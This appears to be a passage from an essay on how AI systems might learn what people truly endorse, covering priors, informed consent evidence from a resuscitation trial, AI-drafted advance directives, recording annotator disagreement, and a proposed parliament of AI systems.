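It is not enough to decide whether Ana is content or lacks self-control, because sensible observers disagree about that. Engineers can therefore keep people's judgments about which interpretations to consider, but place less trust in the odds people assign to them. An assistant that began with even odds on Ana would, after she accepted one offer to lock up her money, put the probability that she endorses saving at $7/8$, or about 88 percent. The same acceptance left Ben at 44 percent and Clara at 98. Even odds aren't neutral either, since they discard whatever Ben or Clara actually knew about gamblers, but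 they give what Ana does next more weight than her two neighbors' prior opinions.

### What to add, and what each addition assumes

Sensible priors lead to different conclusions about Ana, so an assistant needs evidence that ordinary predictions don't provide. Each way of getting that evidence requires its own assumptions.

| Addition | What it can supply | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Asking people | Avowed values, including those that seldom show in conduct | They are candid and know the answer, and the wording doesn't produce it |
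| Informing them first | Answers that rest on fewer mistakes | Whoever informs them picks the relevant facts and presents them fairly |
| Letting them revise | Answers closer to what they endorse | The later answer comes from more thought, not from fatigue or a wish to agree |
| Recording disagreement | A warning about where the prior is least trustworthy | The disagreement is more than noise, and someone has decided what to do about it |

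The best evidence for informing people comes from a trial that did not involve AI. Becker, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *A Randomized Trial of Shared Decision-Making in Code Status Discussions*, randomly assigned 206 junior doctors in six Swiss hospitals to one of two workshops. The first taught general communication skills. The second taught doctors to discuss resuscitation using a checklist and a decision aid that showed its realistic outcomes. The doctors then asked 2,663 patients whether they wanted resuscitation. Among patients whose doctors attended the second workshop, 50.0 percent declined it, compared with 37.2 percent of the others. These patients were also less uncertain about their decision, scoring 14.4 against 21.8 on a 100-point scale, and most of the difference in choices remained a month later.

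Because doctors were randomly assigned to their training, the two groups of patients should have been similar. So in a population like this one, at least about one patient in eight would answer differently after the fuller discussion. A predictor that matched every answer given under usual care would get that many of the informed answers wrong. The informed answers are probably closer to what the patients would stand by, although the doctors may have steered some patients. Patients of the specially trained doctors reported slightly more pressure (0.7 versus 0.4 on a ten-point scale).

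The system could let people revise its predictions. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion that an AI draft a person's advance directive, a document that sets out treatment wishes, for the person to approve or edit while still able to. Ruth would then have read and agreed to what began as a guess about her. This assumes that she would notice a wrong guess. Experiments on choice blindness, in which people defended answers they had never given, are a reason to doubt that. The system could ask for her own answer before showing her the draft. She would also need to repeat this from time to time, since *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably.

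*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* proposes searching a patient's messages and posts instead of predicting her wishes. If they contain evidence of what she wanted, a search tool can show her family her exact words, and if they contain none, a prediction may mislead. People who knew her would still have to interpret what she wrote. If Ruth wrote "never put me on a machine" on the evening after a friend's funeral, Paul has to decide how much she meant it.

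Disagreement is the easiest of these things to record, but programmers often discard it. If all ten people label one headline as clickbait and only six of them label another that way, a majority rule stores the same label for both. Keeping the votes would show where human judgments diverge, which Armstrong asks programmers to look out for. An assistant could likewise record that Nora orders cigarettes on Fridays and regrets it on Sundays, without deciding too early whether the order or the regret reflects her real preference.

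One way to act on recorded disagreement is Dale and Saad's proposed parliament of AI systems with deliberately different outlooks, such as a utilitarian, a defender of strict moral duties and a champion of common sense. The parliament may act only when most or all of its members agree. Dale and Saad designed it to keep a single powerful system from being carried away by a debunking argument, but it could also stop an assistant from acting when its members interpret Ana differently. It works only if the members don't share the same errors, and three copies of one model with different instructions might well share them. It also assumes that waiting is safer than acting, which Dale and Saad acknowledge is false in combat or on a highway. The assumption also fails for a patient whose heart has stopped, because doing nothing means letting her die. The doctors can't wait for agreement, so the most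 useful question to ask Ruth beforehand may be which mistake she would prefer they make.
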